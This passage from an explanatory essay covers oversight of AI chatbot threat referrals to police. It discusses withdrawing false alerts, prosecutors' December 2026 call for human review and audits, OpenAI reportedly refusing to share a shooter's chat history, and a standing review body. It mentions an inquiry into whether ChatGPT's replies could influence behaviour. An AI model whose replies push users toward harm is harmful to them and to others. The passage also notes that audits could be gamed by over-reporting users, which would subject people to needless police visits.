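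A correction should reach everyone who received the alert. If a company decides that a referral was a mistake, it can withdraw the allegation in writing to the police force it called. The police may need to keep a record of the visit, but they can add that the alert was false. Without that note, an officer who responds to a later call may arrive expecting someone dangerous.

Some pressure for checks comes from prosecutors rather than legislatures. In December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, and audit their safety policies (WSOC-TV, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*). An audit would need to cover false alarms as well as missed threats, or companies could pass it by reporting far more people.

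Outsiders may currently have to sue to find out what happened. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. The province's privacy commissioner first asked for information in February, and OpenAI is contesting the commissioner's order for records. According to The Canadian Press, the commissioner's office is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour.

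A standing review body with a legal right to the records could start work within days of a death. It should also read a sample of similar alerts that the same service dismissed without any known harm, since one death cannot show whether the threshold was too high.
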